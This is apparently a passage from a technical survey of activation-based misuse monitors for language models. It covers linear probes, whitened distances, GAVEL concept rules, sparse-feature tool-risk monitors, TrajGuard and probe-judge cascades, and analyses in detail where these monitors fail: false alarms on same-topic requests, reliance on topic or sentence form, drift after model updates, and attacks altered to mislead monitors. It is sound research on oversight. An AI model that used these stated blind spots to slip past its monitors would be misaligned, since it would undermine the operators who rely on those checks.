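A direction can also stop working when the developer updates the model. In the Gemma 3 family, a direction fitted to the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the instruction-following version, while a direction fitted to that version caught 75%. The AUROC fell only to 0.92, so an operator who checked only AUROC could easily miss the problem. The other three families had much smaller losses.

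By contrast, removing a model's tendency to refuse changed the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003. The probe can therefore flag harmful requests that the model does not refuse, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about.

### Distance after whitening

A company's rules for its chatbot may be dozens of pages long, and nobody can collect examples of every possible violation. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) therefore model compliant conversations and measure how far a new one departs from them. Unlike a drift score, their distance measure accounts for compliant conversations varying more in some directions than in others.

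Let μ be the average activation of the compliant conversations. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the directions in which those activations vary most, at right angles to one another, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Whitening subtracts the average and then divides the distance along each direction by the standard deviation √λᵢ, so that compliant activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. The score s is the length of the resulting vector:

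s(x)² = Σᵢ (uᵢ · (a(x) − μ))² / λᵢ

If the sum includes every direction, s is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a point is.

Suppose compliant activations average (10, 0, 0). The second axis reflects subject matter and has a standard deviation of 5. The third reflects the action and has a standard deviation of 1.

| Response | Activation | Drift score | Whitened distance |
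|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, less usual subject | (10, 5, 0) | 0.11 | 1 |
| Violation, usual subject | (10, 0, 3) | 0.04 | 3 |

Cosine distance ranks the compliant response as more unusual than the violation. Whitening reverses the ranking because it gives less weight to differences in subject, which are common among compliant responses, and more weight to differences in action, which are rare among them.

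The actual method gives up part of this advantage, since Rachmil and colleagues keep only the 15 directions with the greatest variance. In the example, keeping only the subject axis would give the violation a distance of zero. They have a practical reason for this. Each policy category supplies at most 80 compliant examples, and an activation has thousands of entries, so estimates of the smaller variances would be very unreliable. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, whitening with 15 directions had an F1 score of 82%, compared with 67% for the Mahalanobis distance. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of alarms that are correct and the share of violations caught.)

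The method is "training-free" only in the sense that it has no weights to fit by gradient descent. It still needs labelled violations to choose a layer and a threshold. For each rule, Rachmil and colleagues had GPT-4o write a prompt, one answer that follows the rule, and one that breaks it. They tested the detector on DynaBench, a set of dialogues between customers and business chatbots.

| Detector | F1 on DynaBench |
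|---|---|
| Whitening, Qwen2.5-7B | 86% |
| Whitening, Qwen3-8B | 78% |
| DynaGuard-8B, a fine-tuned text model | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 70% |
| Linear probe for all categories, Qwen3-8B | 64% |
| Separate linear probe per category, Qwen3-8B | 45% |

The paper gives two figures for whitening on Qwen2.5-7B, 86% here and 82% in the comparison with the Mahalanobis distance.

In earlier comparisons, fitted classifiers usually beat distances, but here a distance beat the linear probes. Rachmil and colleagues suggest that the probes had too few violations to learn from. The probes may also have done worse because the synthetic examples were mostly single exchanges, while the test dialogues had several turns.

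The comparison with text monitors is weaker than the table suggests. Before using GPT-5.1 to check their synthetic data, Rachmil and colleagues tested it on DynaBench, where it agreed with 96% of the labels. A stronger judge could therefore find nearly all the violations from the text alone. DynaBench also supplies only finished dialogues, so the activations came from a second model that read them afterwards. The results show that a 7-billion-parameter model's activations make a good text classifier that needs little compute, but they can't show whether the chatbot's own activations contained signs of a violation that were missing from the text.

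Many of these violations are on-topic. In one dialogue, a landscaping company's agent is allowed to give discounts of up to 15% but refuses a customer who asks for about that much. The two answers in each calibration pair respond to the same prompt, so their topic is roughly the same, but Rachmil and colleagues don't report matching the test dialogues this way.

A closer test of on-topic misuse used 50 records of agents handling airline bookings. In half of them, the agent broke the airline's rules. The detector's AUROC was 0.87, but at the threshold set on synthetic data its F1 was only 0.67, the same as it would get by flagging all 50 records. A new threshold based on 14 labelled records raised the F1 to 0.86, but those records apparently came from the same 50.

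False alarms are the main obstacle to using the method. The detector flagged 14% to 17% of compliant dialogues in the five most common DynaBench categories and 41% for rules on health privacy. Rachmil and colleagues leave performance at low false-alarm rates to future work.

### Rules over named concepts

Another approach is to detect the subject and the action separately and raise an alarm only for certain combinations. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, define 23 named concepts, which they call cognitive elements. Some are topics, such as taxation, and others are things the model does, such as making a threat or presenting itself as human. An operator combines them into rules with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority is

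threat AND taxation.

This rule applies only when a text contains a threat and the threat concerns tax. A question about a tax return and a villain's threat in a short story each meet only one of these conditions. The rule therefore depends on the topic, which a linear readout could ignore in the two-axis toy example.

To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected 300 short texts for each concept. They asked the model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and recorded activations from several layers as it wrote. A small neural network then learned to estimate the probability that each concept was present in each stretch of new text. A concept counts as present if it appears anywhere within a window of tokens, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. Two concepts can therefore satisfy a rule even if they occur in unrelated parts of a long conversation.

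The operator can add a rule without retraining, as long as the rule uses existing concepts. When an alarm goes off, a reviewer can see which rule fired and which words activated each concept. The concept names come from the training texts, though, and nobody has tested whether the detector responds to a feature that the model uses for the named concept.

The tests partly held the topic fixed. For each of nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. For racism, for example, the harmless conversations include questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups. Fifty of the harmful conversations in each category were used to set thresholds. The harmful and harmless conversations aren't matched pairs, and all of them are synthetic.

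With Mistral 7B, GAVEL had an AUROC of at least 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of at most 2% in every category. A classifier trained on activations from whole categories of misuse had a similar average AUROC, 0.97, but its false-alarm rate averaged 7% and reached 35% for phishing. Separating the concepts seems to have helped GAVEL ignore the shared subject matter.

GAVEL flagged 0.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection but 8.8% from another, UltraChat. An operator with traffic like UltraChat's would get 8,800 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, far more than the results on closely related test conversations suggested.

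A GPT-4 judge that read the text and was told what to look for matched GAVEL on the original conversations, but did much worse when Rozenfeld and colleagues altered them to mislead a monitor. They also tested a subtle kind of on-topic misuse, in which a model works self-promotion into medical advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations by looking for healthcare together with attempts to build trust, while the judge caught 24%. But honest, reassuring medical advice can also build trust, so it could satisfy the same rule. The 73% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate on such advice.

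### Sparse features for tool risk

An agent can do damage with a single command, so a monitor would ideally raise an alarm before the agent issues it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built such a monitor at the bank Barclays for two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each step, it averages the activations of the last 32 tokens at several layers. A sparse autoencoder converts each average into features, which two linear classifiers take as input. One predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and the other predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk.

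Tatsat and Shater used lists of keywords to assign risk levels to calls. Low-risk calls mostly look something up. Medium-risk calls create or change something within limits, and high-risk calls include logging in, sending messages outside the organisation and running dangerous commands.

On test data from the same source as the training data, the risk classifier was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS. Always predicting "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time, because 876 of the 987 calls were low risk. The classifier's results on high-risk calls are more informative. It caught 49 of 69, or 71%, and wrongly labelled 20 of the other 918 calls as high risk, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The results for Gemma were similar, with 69% of high-risk calls caught and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

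Tatsat and Shater also trained the same classifiers on the raw activations, without the sparse autoencoder. On the held-out data, the raw activations predicted both tool need and risk better in both models. On a second benchmark, neither version was consistently better. They kept the sparse features because a reviewer can inspect them, which matters in a bank that has to explain its decisions.

It is less clear how much a reviewer would learn from them. A language model labeled each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly. For Gemma, the leading features for risk concern usernames, passwords and logging in. For GPT-OSS, they include password generation, but also "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". The password features make sense, but they describe a topic, so a harmless lookup of the company's password policy might activate them too.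 Tatsat and Shater did not hold the topic fixed, so their tests don't measure how often this happens.

Tatsat and Shater tested whether the features affected the monitor's predictions. Setting the ten leading features for tool need to zero changed the GPT-OSS classifier's prediction in four of ten cases. Removing 200 features changed the Gemma classifier's prediction in only one of ten. These experiments show which features the classifier relies on but, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, not that those features cause the agent to call a tool, so the monitor is not mechanistic in the narrow sense.

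A tool call's risk level also doesn't show whether the call is misuse. Voroshilov's mailing agent was authorised to send client updates, although sending them counts as high risk on this scale. The database query that left out a condition only looked up contacts, so it would probably count as low risk. A monitor of this kind could help an operator decide which calls to check, but it would need to compare the calls with the agent's instructions to find the violation.

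### Trajectories through a response

A request can look ordinary while the response becomes harmful. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreak prompts with the responses they produced. At the end of the prompt, the model's activations often overlapped with those of harmless requests, but they moved towards those of openly harmful requests as the model wrote its answer. Vicuna 7B's average activations shifted almost immediately, while Llama 2 7B's took more than 37 tokens.

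TrajGuard follows this movement with two whitened distances. Using 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions, Liu and colleagues estimated an average and a pattern of variation for each class. At each new token t, the raw score is

rₜ = d_harmless(aₜ) − d_harmful(aₜ),

where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class. The score rises as the activation moves away from harmless instructions and towards harmful ones. Rachmil and colleagues' method measures only the departure from normal, so a harmless but unusual response can score high. Here such a response would be far from both classes, and the two distances would partly cancel.

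Single tokens give noisy scores. TrajGuard therefore averages over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over eight layers. The result mₜ updates a running score:

pₜ = α mₜ + (1 − α) pₜ₋₁

The alarm goes off when the running score, pₜ, stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the running score starts at 0. If mₜ jumps to 4 for one token and returns to 0, the running score goes 2, 1, 0.5, and the alarm doesn't go off. If mₜ stays at 2, the running score goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, and the alarm goes off at the third token.

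The alarm pauses the response while a language model checks the prompt and the text so far. In the experiments, the monitored model itself did this check. If the check classifies the text as harmful, the response ends. Otherwise, the running score resets and the monitored model continues the response.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models and report an average defence rate of 95%, with false alarms below 1.5%. These figures are for the distance score and the judge combined. The defence rate also seems to include attacks that the model would have refused on its own. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response a harm score of 5, so some partly harmful responses may count as defences.

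The comparison with text monitors favours TrajGuard because Liu and colleagues ran the two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, only on the prompts. By the time TrajGuard raises an alarm, part of the harmful answer is already visible, so a fair baseline would run a text monitor on the same partial response. TrajGuard's clearest advantage is its low overhead, since it checks each token in about 5 milliseconds and calls the judge only when the score stays high.

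The tests did not hold the topic fixed either. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones from XSTest and Alpaca. A response that explains a dangerous subject for a legitimate reason might also move towards the harmful instructions, and the experiments don't measure how far.

### Changes from layer to layer

A signal also changes across the model's layers, and the best layer to read depends on what the detector is meant to detect. When Rachmil and colleagues used whitening on Llama 3.1 8B, violations involving leaked information were easiest to detect in the early layers (peak AUROC 0.93), and those involving transactions in the late layers (peak AUROC 0.98). Tatsat and Shater found 13 of the 20 leading features for tool need in the last of the six GPT-OSS layers they read.

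A poor result at one layer can also come from the readout. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer found that the difference between class averages fell below an AUROC of 0.80 at layers 2 to 20, while a direction fitted to the angles between activations stayed above 0.95.

The harmful-intent probes and the whitening method use labelled examples to choose a single layer. That layer may not suit new data, and with few examples the choice can be partly luck. Averaging over several layers, as TrajGuard does, avoids relying on one layer but can dilute a signal that appears in only a few. Such dilution may have hurt Latent Guard's performance on the reworded prompts.

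## Experiments with harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Many tests of activation detectors compare harmful requests with harmless ones on other subjects. A probe can do well on such a test by detecting dangerous subjects, just as a drift score can do well by detecting a change of subject.

When harmful and harmless requests share a topic, these two shortcuts lead to opposite errors. In an assistant for fraud investigators, fraud is the expected subject, so a drift score would be low for both an investigator and a fraudster, and the monitor would let both through. A probe that has only learned to recognise dangerous subjects would flag both. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests can show whether a probe tells the two apart.

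### A probe trained on broad data and tested on matched pairs

Schwarz built 450 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. The harmful request asks for something that would materially help someone cause harm, while the harmless one asks for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or prevention. Schwarz withholds the texts because some are sensitive, but a pair might be "Write a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password" and "Mark the phrases in this message that try to trick an employee into revealing a password".

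The probes use the direction between the average harmful and average harmless activation, as in Llorente-Saguer's work on harmful intent. Schwarz fitted one probe for each of five open models on broad collections of requests, using none of the matched pairs. Schwarz set each threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests in a separate part of the broad data would raise an alarm, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs.

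| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
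| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The other 380 pairs, which Schwarz divided into three sets, gave similar results. AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.344, and the probes flagged 47% to 100% of the harmless requests.

At the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most three of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that look dangerous and are commonly used to check for false alarms. An operator who relied on that result would expect almost no false alarms, but their probe would block most legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

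### Correct order without a usable threshold

The probes did respond to the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless counterpart in at least 58 of the 70 pairs. To see why this isn't enough, suppose a score is the sum of two parts. One depends on how dangerous the topic seems, and the other is 0.5 for a harmful action and -0.5 for a harmless one.

| Topic | Topic part | Harmful request | Harmless request |
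|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 8.5 | 9 | 8 |
| Burglary | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Tax fraud | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in every pair. But AUROC compares each harmful request with every harmless one, including those on other topics, and the harmful request scores higher in only six of these nine comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.67.

No single threshold works well either. A threshold of 2.5 catches all three harmful requests but flags two of the harmless ones. Raising it to 8.5 removes the false alarms but catches only the request about poisons. A separate threshold for each topic would separate all the harmful requests from the harmless ones in this example, but the operator would need to identify each request's topic and have labelled requests for every topic. In practice, requests also arrive one at a time, without a matching request on the same topic for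 comparison.

Schwarz tested whether the two requests in a pair share something like this topic part by comparing each harmful request with harmless requests from other pairs in the same broad category. For Llama, the harmful request scored higher in 83% of the true pairs but only 71% of these shuffled pairs. The difference was in the same direction for all five models and clear for four. This fits the topic explanation, though the two requests in a pair may also share wording or sentence structure.

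Moving the threshold helped only partly. Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the others. The average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests flagged was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwarz calls this pattern an "entanglement wall" and sets numerical criteria for it. The Llama model and both Mistral models met all of them. The two Qwen models gave mixed results. The criteria required an error of at least 20%, and both Qwen models averaged 23% with the new thresholds, but the statistical uncertainty was too large to rule out an error below 20%.

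### Other ways to read the same models

The wall is specific to particular probes, because other readouts gave very different results on the same 70 pairs. The first two rows of this table cover all five models, and the last two cover only the three smaller ones.

| Readout | Training data | AUROC | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction between averages | Broad collections | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
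| Logistic regression | Broad collections | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Whitened difference of averages | Requests in 43 categories | 0.945–0.974 | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| Three kinds of classifier | Other matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 | not reported | not reported |

Logistic regression trained on the broad data improved the ranking and removed most of the false alarms, but it missed more harmful requests. With a threshold set by the same rule, it caught at least 92% of harmful requests in the broad data but missed between a third and just over half of those in the matched pairs.

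The whitened readout was trained on a larger collection, which Schwarz had sorted into 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Whitening may have reduced the influence of topic. The readout ranked all 70 pairs correctly in all three models. On the other matched sets, its thresholds caught 81% to 91% of harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of harmless ones.

That is much better than the original probes, without any training on the pairs. But Schwarz chose this readout for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so the test may overstate its performance. The training data, pooling and prompt format also differed from those of the original probes, so the improvement can't be credited to whitening alone.

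The classifiers in the last row were trained directly on matched pairs and tested on others. Those trained on the main set also did well on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs, with AUROCs between 0.930 and 0.982. The activations therefore contain information that separates these harmful and harmless requests, but the probes trained on broad data made poor use of it.

Monitoring the response instead of the request does not by itself solve the problem. Schwarz also tested a monitor that uses cosine similarity to compare activations early in the response with stored harmful and harmless examples. It ranked the pairs fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.948, but at its fixed threshold it flagged 46% to 74% of the harmless twins and 63% to 70% of the safe XSTest prompts.

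### Word counts and embeddings on the matched pairs

Schwarz also trained text classifiers on the broad data and on the matched pairs. The next table gives their AUROCs on the main set of 70 pairs, with logistic regression on activations for comparison.

| Input | Trained on broad data | Trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Character sequences | 0.567 | 0.954 |
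| MiniLM sentence embeddings | not tested | 0.908 |
| Activations | 0.799–0.893 | 0.986–0.995 |

The two text classifiers trained on broad data had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on that data but were almost at chance on the pairs. A detector can therefore do very well on the usual datasets just by learning their vocabulary. AUROC fell less with activations, which is some evidence that they carry a more general signal than word counts. The experiment doesn't show that activations transfer better than embeddings, because Schwarz did not train an embedding classifier on the broad data.

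Even a classifier that used only word counts separated most harmful requests from harmless ones after training on matched pairs. The two requests in each pair share roughly the same topic but use different words. In the password example, a classifier could learn that "write" often begins a harmful request and "mark" a harmless one. Such cues may work within a set that one person designed but fail on requests from real users.

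A classifier using embeddings from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, had an AUROC of 0.908, so the embeddings contain a good deal of information about the requested action. A drift score might not use that information, but Schwarz did not test one. The average of the two error rates, calculated as before, was 20% for the embedding classifier, 12% for the word-count classifier, and 4% to 11% for the activation classifiers.

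Another comparison in Schwarz's paper seems to contradict this advantage. It reports "activation-minus-text-proxy" increments in AUROC of −0.002 for Llama, −0.002 for Mistral and −0.005 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all three confidence intervals include zero. These increments can't be simple differences between the classifiers above, because the activation classifiers scored 0.980 to 0.995 and the best text classifier scored 0.955, a difference of 0.025 to 0.040 in favour of activations.

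The appendix describes the increments as how much activations improve prediction when a text classifier is already available. This suggests that Schwarz compared a text classifier with a combined model that also received an activation score, but the appendix doesn't name the classifier or explain how Schwarz combined the scores.

The missing details matter because adding a score with an AUROC of 0.99 to one with an AUROC of 0.955 would normally improve the weaker score. The comparison may have used a weaker activation score, such as one from a probe trained on the broad data, or a stronger text classifier than those in the main results. Until the calculation is clear, the increments are weak evidence that activations add nothing to text. The higher AUROC of activations alone doesn't show that they add something either, because the two classifiers could still miss the same requests.

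### How closely the pairs match

Schwarz's paper is a single-author preprint, and only one person labelled the pairs. As a partial check, Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol label the 900 requests without seeing the original labels. Its labels matched the originals for 94% of the requests, and removing pairs with disputed or uncertain labels changed the AUROCs by at most 0.023. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the large drop from broad data to matched pairs, unless GPT-5.6 Sol made the same errors.

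The model labeled the two requests as having the same topic in 93% of presentations, but the same kind of phrasing and structure in only 72%. The differences in form mainly weaken the results of classifiers trained on the pairs, because these classifiers could learn any regular difference in form.

The pairs are also synthetic, and all the requests are single messages in English. The false-alarm rates measured on them show what can happen on difficult requests, but not how often an operator would see such requests. Seventy harmless requests are too few to test a false-alarm rate of 1%, since a detector with that rate would flag fewer than one of them on average.

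### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Collections of requests can differ in sentence structure as well as topic, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that probes can rely on this difference too. They trained classifiers on the last layer's activations at the end of each prompt. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training collections, but no model's classifier caught more than 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection kept out of training.

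To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers labeled only 8% to 37% of the new requests harmless and flagged the rest.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase some of these harmless versions to change their form, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This doesn't prove that the classifiers detected harmless meaning, since a classifier that responded only to the original form would also have classified the paraphrases as harmless.

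This experiment differs from Schwarz's because it changes the topic along with the harm. A classifier that simply recognised dangerous topics should have allowed the request about bread. The failure therefore suggests that the classifier relied on sentence form, and perhaps on other habits of the people who wrote each collection. A probe trained on such data may be better at identifying which collection a request came from than what it asks for.

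The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while Schwarz's main probes flagged about 1% or fewer. The two studies used different training data, layers and pooling, so the gap has several possible causes. But the gap does show that one probe's false-alarm rate doesn't necessarily apply to activation monitoring in general.

### The same alarming words about different things

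XSTest was designed to expose detectors that react to keywords. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, it contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes trained on XSTest with activations from four models. Each test used prompt types the probe had not seen, along with the unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. The text baseline was a classifier that counts short sequences of characters, the best of several simple classifiers. A separate test used OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones.

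| Detector | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Character sequences | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text baseline by at least 0.15, which is good evidence that they do more than match alarming words. It is weaker evidence that they can separate harmful from harmless actions on the same topic, because many XSTest contrasts keep the alarming word but change the topic. For example, a detector could distinguish killing a computer process from killing a person by topic alone.

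The margin over text fell to between 0.03 and 0.20 on OR-Bench, where every prompt touches on a sensitive subject. The probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts at their default threshold. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms were concentrated on sensitive requests. However, OR-Bench does not pair its prompts by topic, and its labels come from its own moderation process.

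The text baseline was also quite weak, because it had only 450 training prompts and no pretrained encoder to supply word meanings. In the earlier comparison on reworded prompts, a classifier on sentence embeddings did nearly as well as one on activations, so an embedding classifier might also reduce the probes' advantage on XSTest.

Updating the model can make these false alarms more common even if AUROC hardly changes. On versions of the models further trained on another model's reasoning, the same probes' AUROCs on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, but the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. After such an update, an operator would need to recheck the threshold using harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

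### Technical vocabulary in long conversations

Another problem with a probe that scores every token is that a few technical terms can receive very high scores and determine the result for the whole conversation, much as the word "emergency" did in McKenzie and colleagues' food-delivery example. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, using probes meant to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Harmless conversations between scientists often use the same terms as these requests.

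Earlier developers had already added many harmless technical conversations to the training data, but the false alarms persisted. He and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines its token scores during training. They first average the scores over overlapping windows of 16 tokens, giving a window score z̄ₜ at each position t. The conversation's score is then the average of the K highest window scores:

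z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest windows.

With K = 8, one very high window score counts for only an eighth of the result. This protection is incomplete because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, so one short passage full of technical terms can supply all eight. He and colleagues also penalise uneven window scores in harmless training conversations, which discourages isolated spikes.

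On the biological tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the new method had an AUROC of 0.982, only slightly higher than the 0.974 of a strong existing probe. The gain was much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where He et al. report a 36% improvement in the detection rate.

The chemistry tests show how much the choice of harmless conversations affects the results. The next table uses log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to low false-alarm rates, here over the range from 0.1% to 10%. The harmful requests are the same in every row.

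| Harmless texts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Chats about other subjects | 87.6% | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| Chats about chemistry | 68.0% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Replacing ordinary chats with chemistry chats lowered the score by 12 to 20 percentage points, even though the training data included harmless chemistry questions on topics related to the harmful ones. Technical vocabulary alone can't explain all the errors, since the exam questions contain plenty of it and were very easy to separate. Chemistry chats are probably harder to separate because they resemble the harmful requests in subject and form.

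He and colleagues fine-tuned language models to classify the same conversations from their text, and neither these classifiers nor the probe did better on every topic. On chemistry, they report log-space AUROCs of 76.3% for the probe and 66.4% for the text classifier. With Llama, the two were about equal on biology, and the text classifier did better on general high-stakes conversations, with 74.0% compared with 66.5% for the probe.

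On chemistry, the probe scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher when it used the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream. Some of the information that a probe appears to lack may therefore be easier to read elsewhere in the same model.

He and colleagues still found false alarms in long professional conversations. If scientists discuss a dangerous substance for many turns, high scores can appear throughout the conversation, so requiring several high-scoring windows does little to prevent false alarms.

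### When activations help on a shared topic

In these experiments, activation probes do better than embedding-similarity monitors when the training data includes harmless requests on the same dangerous subjects as the harmful ones. Training on such data makes a probe more likely to give weight to the requested action. If the harmless examples are mostly everyday instructions, the probe can separate them from the harmful ones by subject alone, which leads to false alarms on legitimate work involving dangerous subjects. The chemistry results suggest that better training data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

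Setting the threshold also requires harmless requests on the same topic as the harmful ones. Suppose a security company's assistant receives 1,000 legitimate requests a day about malware. If the results on Schwarz's matched pairs carried over, even the best of the original probes would flag about 690 of them. The whitened readout would flag between 50 and 260, which is still a heavy load for reviewers. The company would learn very little about either number from tests on ordinary office requests.

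An operator who can collect such examples can also use them to train a classifier on embeddings. On Schwarz's pairs, activations did better than embeddings after this training, but the only encoder tested was small. A stronger encoder, or a language model that reads the request, would be a harder comparison.

The experiments also leave out a large part of on-topic misuse. Nearly all their harmful requests are about subjects that already seem dangerous. Voroshilov's mailing agent worked on client updates, an ordinary subject, and broke a rule that applied only to its firm. A probe for dangerous subjects would probably miss that violation, and the training data for a probe trained on harmful requests would include no examples of the firm's rule.

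## Experiments that combine text and activation signals

Activation classifiers beat text classifiers on Schwarz's matched pairs, but an operator who already runs a text monitor needs to know what a probe would add. It might catch misuse that the text monitor misses, or it might catch much the same misuse for less money or before the model has written anything. Only catching additional misuse requires the two monitors to make different mistakes, and published gains often mix this benefit with the other two.

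In most of these experiments, the text monitor is a language model that judges a request or transcript. It can respond to what is being requested, so it is a much stronger monitor than a drift score, and a probe has less room to improve on it.

### Averaging a probe with a language model

McKenzie and colleagues combined their activation probes for high-stakes conversations with a language model that reads the text. The probe scores every conversation, and the language model also scores the k% whose probe scores are closest to the median. The system averages the two scores for those conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest. McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the language model the conversations with the highest or lowest probe scores, and using the larger of the two scores or the language model's score alone. Selecting conversations near the median and averaging the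 scores worked most consistently.

Half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median is a sensible place to look for uncertain cases. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a good probe would put nearly all the harmful requests in the top few percent. With k = 10, the language model would then read only the requests between the 45th and 55th percentiles, which are almost all harmless. McKenzie and colleagues advise against selecting requests this way in a deployed system.

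The language models varied widely in strength. Averaged over six test sets, a prompted Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.713, while the attention probe had 0.916. The strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, had 0.929 in one part of the paper and 0.970 in another.

Many combinations of the probe and a language model performed better than either one alone. Adding a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma improved the result even though that model was weaker than the probe, but adding the prompted version made the result much worse. No combination beat the best result of Llama 3.3 70B alone, so the probe only reduced the compute needed there.

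There is some evidence that the probe and the language models make different mistakes. The probe clearly beat every text monitor except Llama 3.3 70B on Aya Redteaming, a collection of adversarial prompts, but did worse than nearly all of them on a collection of texts about mental health. However, averaging two noisy scores often helps even when both come from the same kind of monitor. To find out whether activations add anything beyond this effect, a researcher would need to compare the gain from averaging the probe with a language model to the gain from averaging two language models of similar strength.

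McKenzie and colleagues report AUROC for the combinations, but not detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best language model alone caught 55% of high-stakes cases, 12 percentage points more than the best probe.

The evidence is clearer that combining the two signals saves computation. When a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B read only 40% of the conversations and the probe handled the rest, the results were as good as when Llama read all of them. The attention probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token to the monitored model's work, while Llama adds about 16 billion.

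McKenzie and colleagues also tested a classifier based on word counts, which did far worse than the attention probe. But they had used a similar classifier to remove training examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the answer, so the word-count classifier had fewer cues to learn from.

### Cascades for cyberattack requests

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on every input, and a more compute-intensive one only where the first one's score is inconclusive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Cyberattack detection is a good setting for studying on-topic misuse because legitimate security work involves the same subjects and often the same techniques.

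Their cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score f:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| f ≤ τ₁ | Pass the request |
| τ₁ < f < τ₂ | Ask the language model |
| f ≥ τ₂ | Flag the request |

The operator can place this uncertain band anywhere in the range of scores, so it doesn't depend on half of the requests being harmful.

The main text monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the request, and the probe read activations from the same model. Kramár and colleagues scored each monitor by a weighted error. When they set thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security request less than half as much as a miss. Flash had an error of 2.04%, and the probe they selected had an error of 2.64%.

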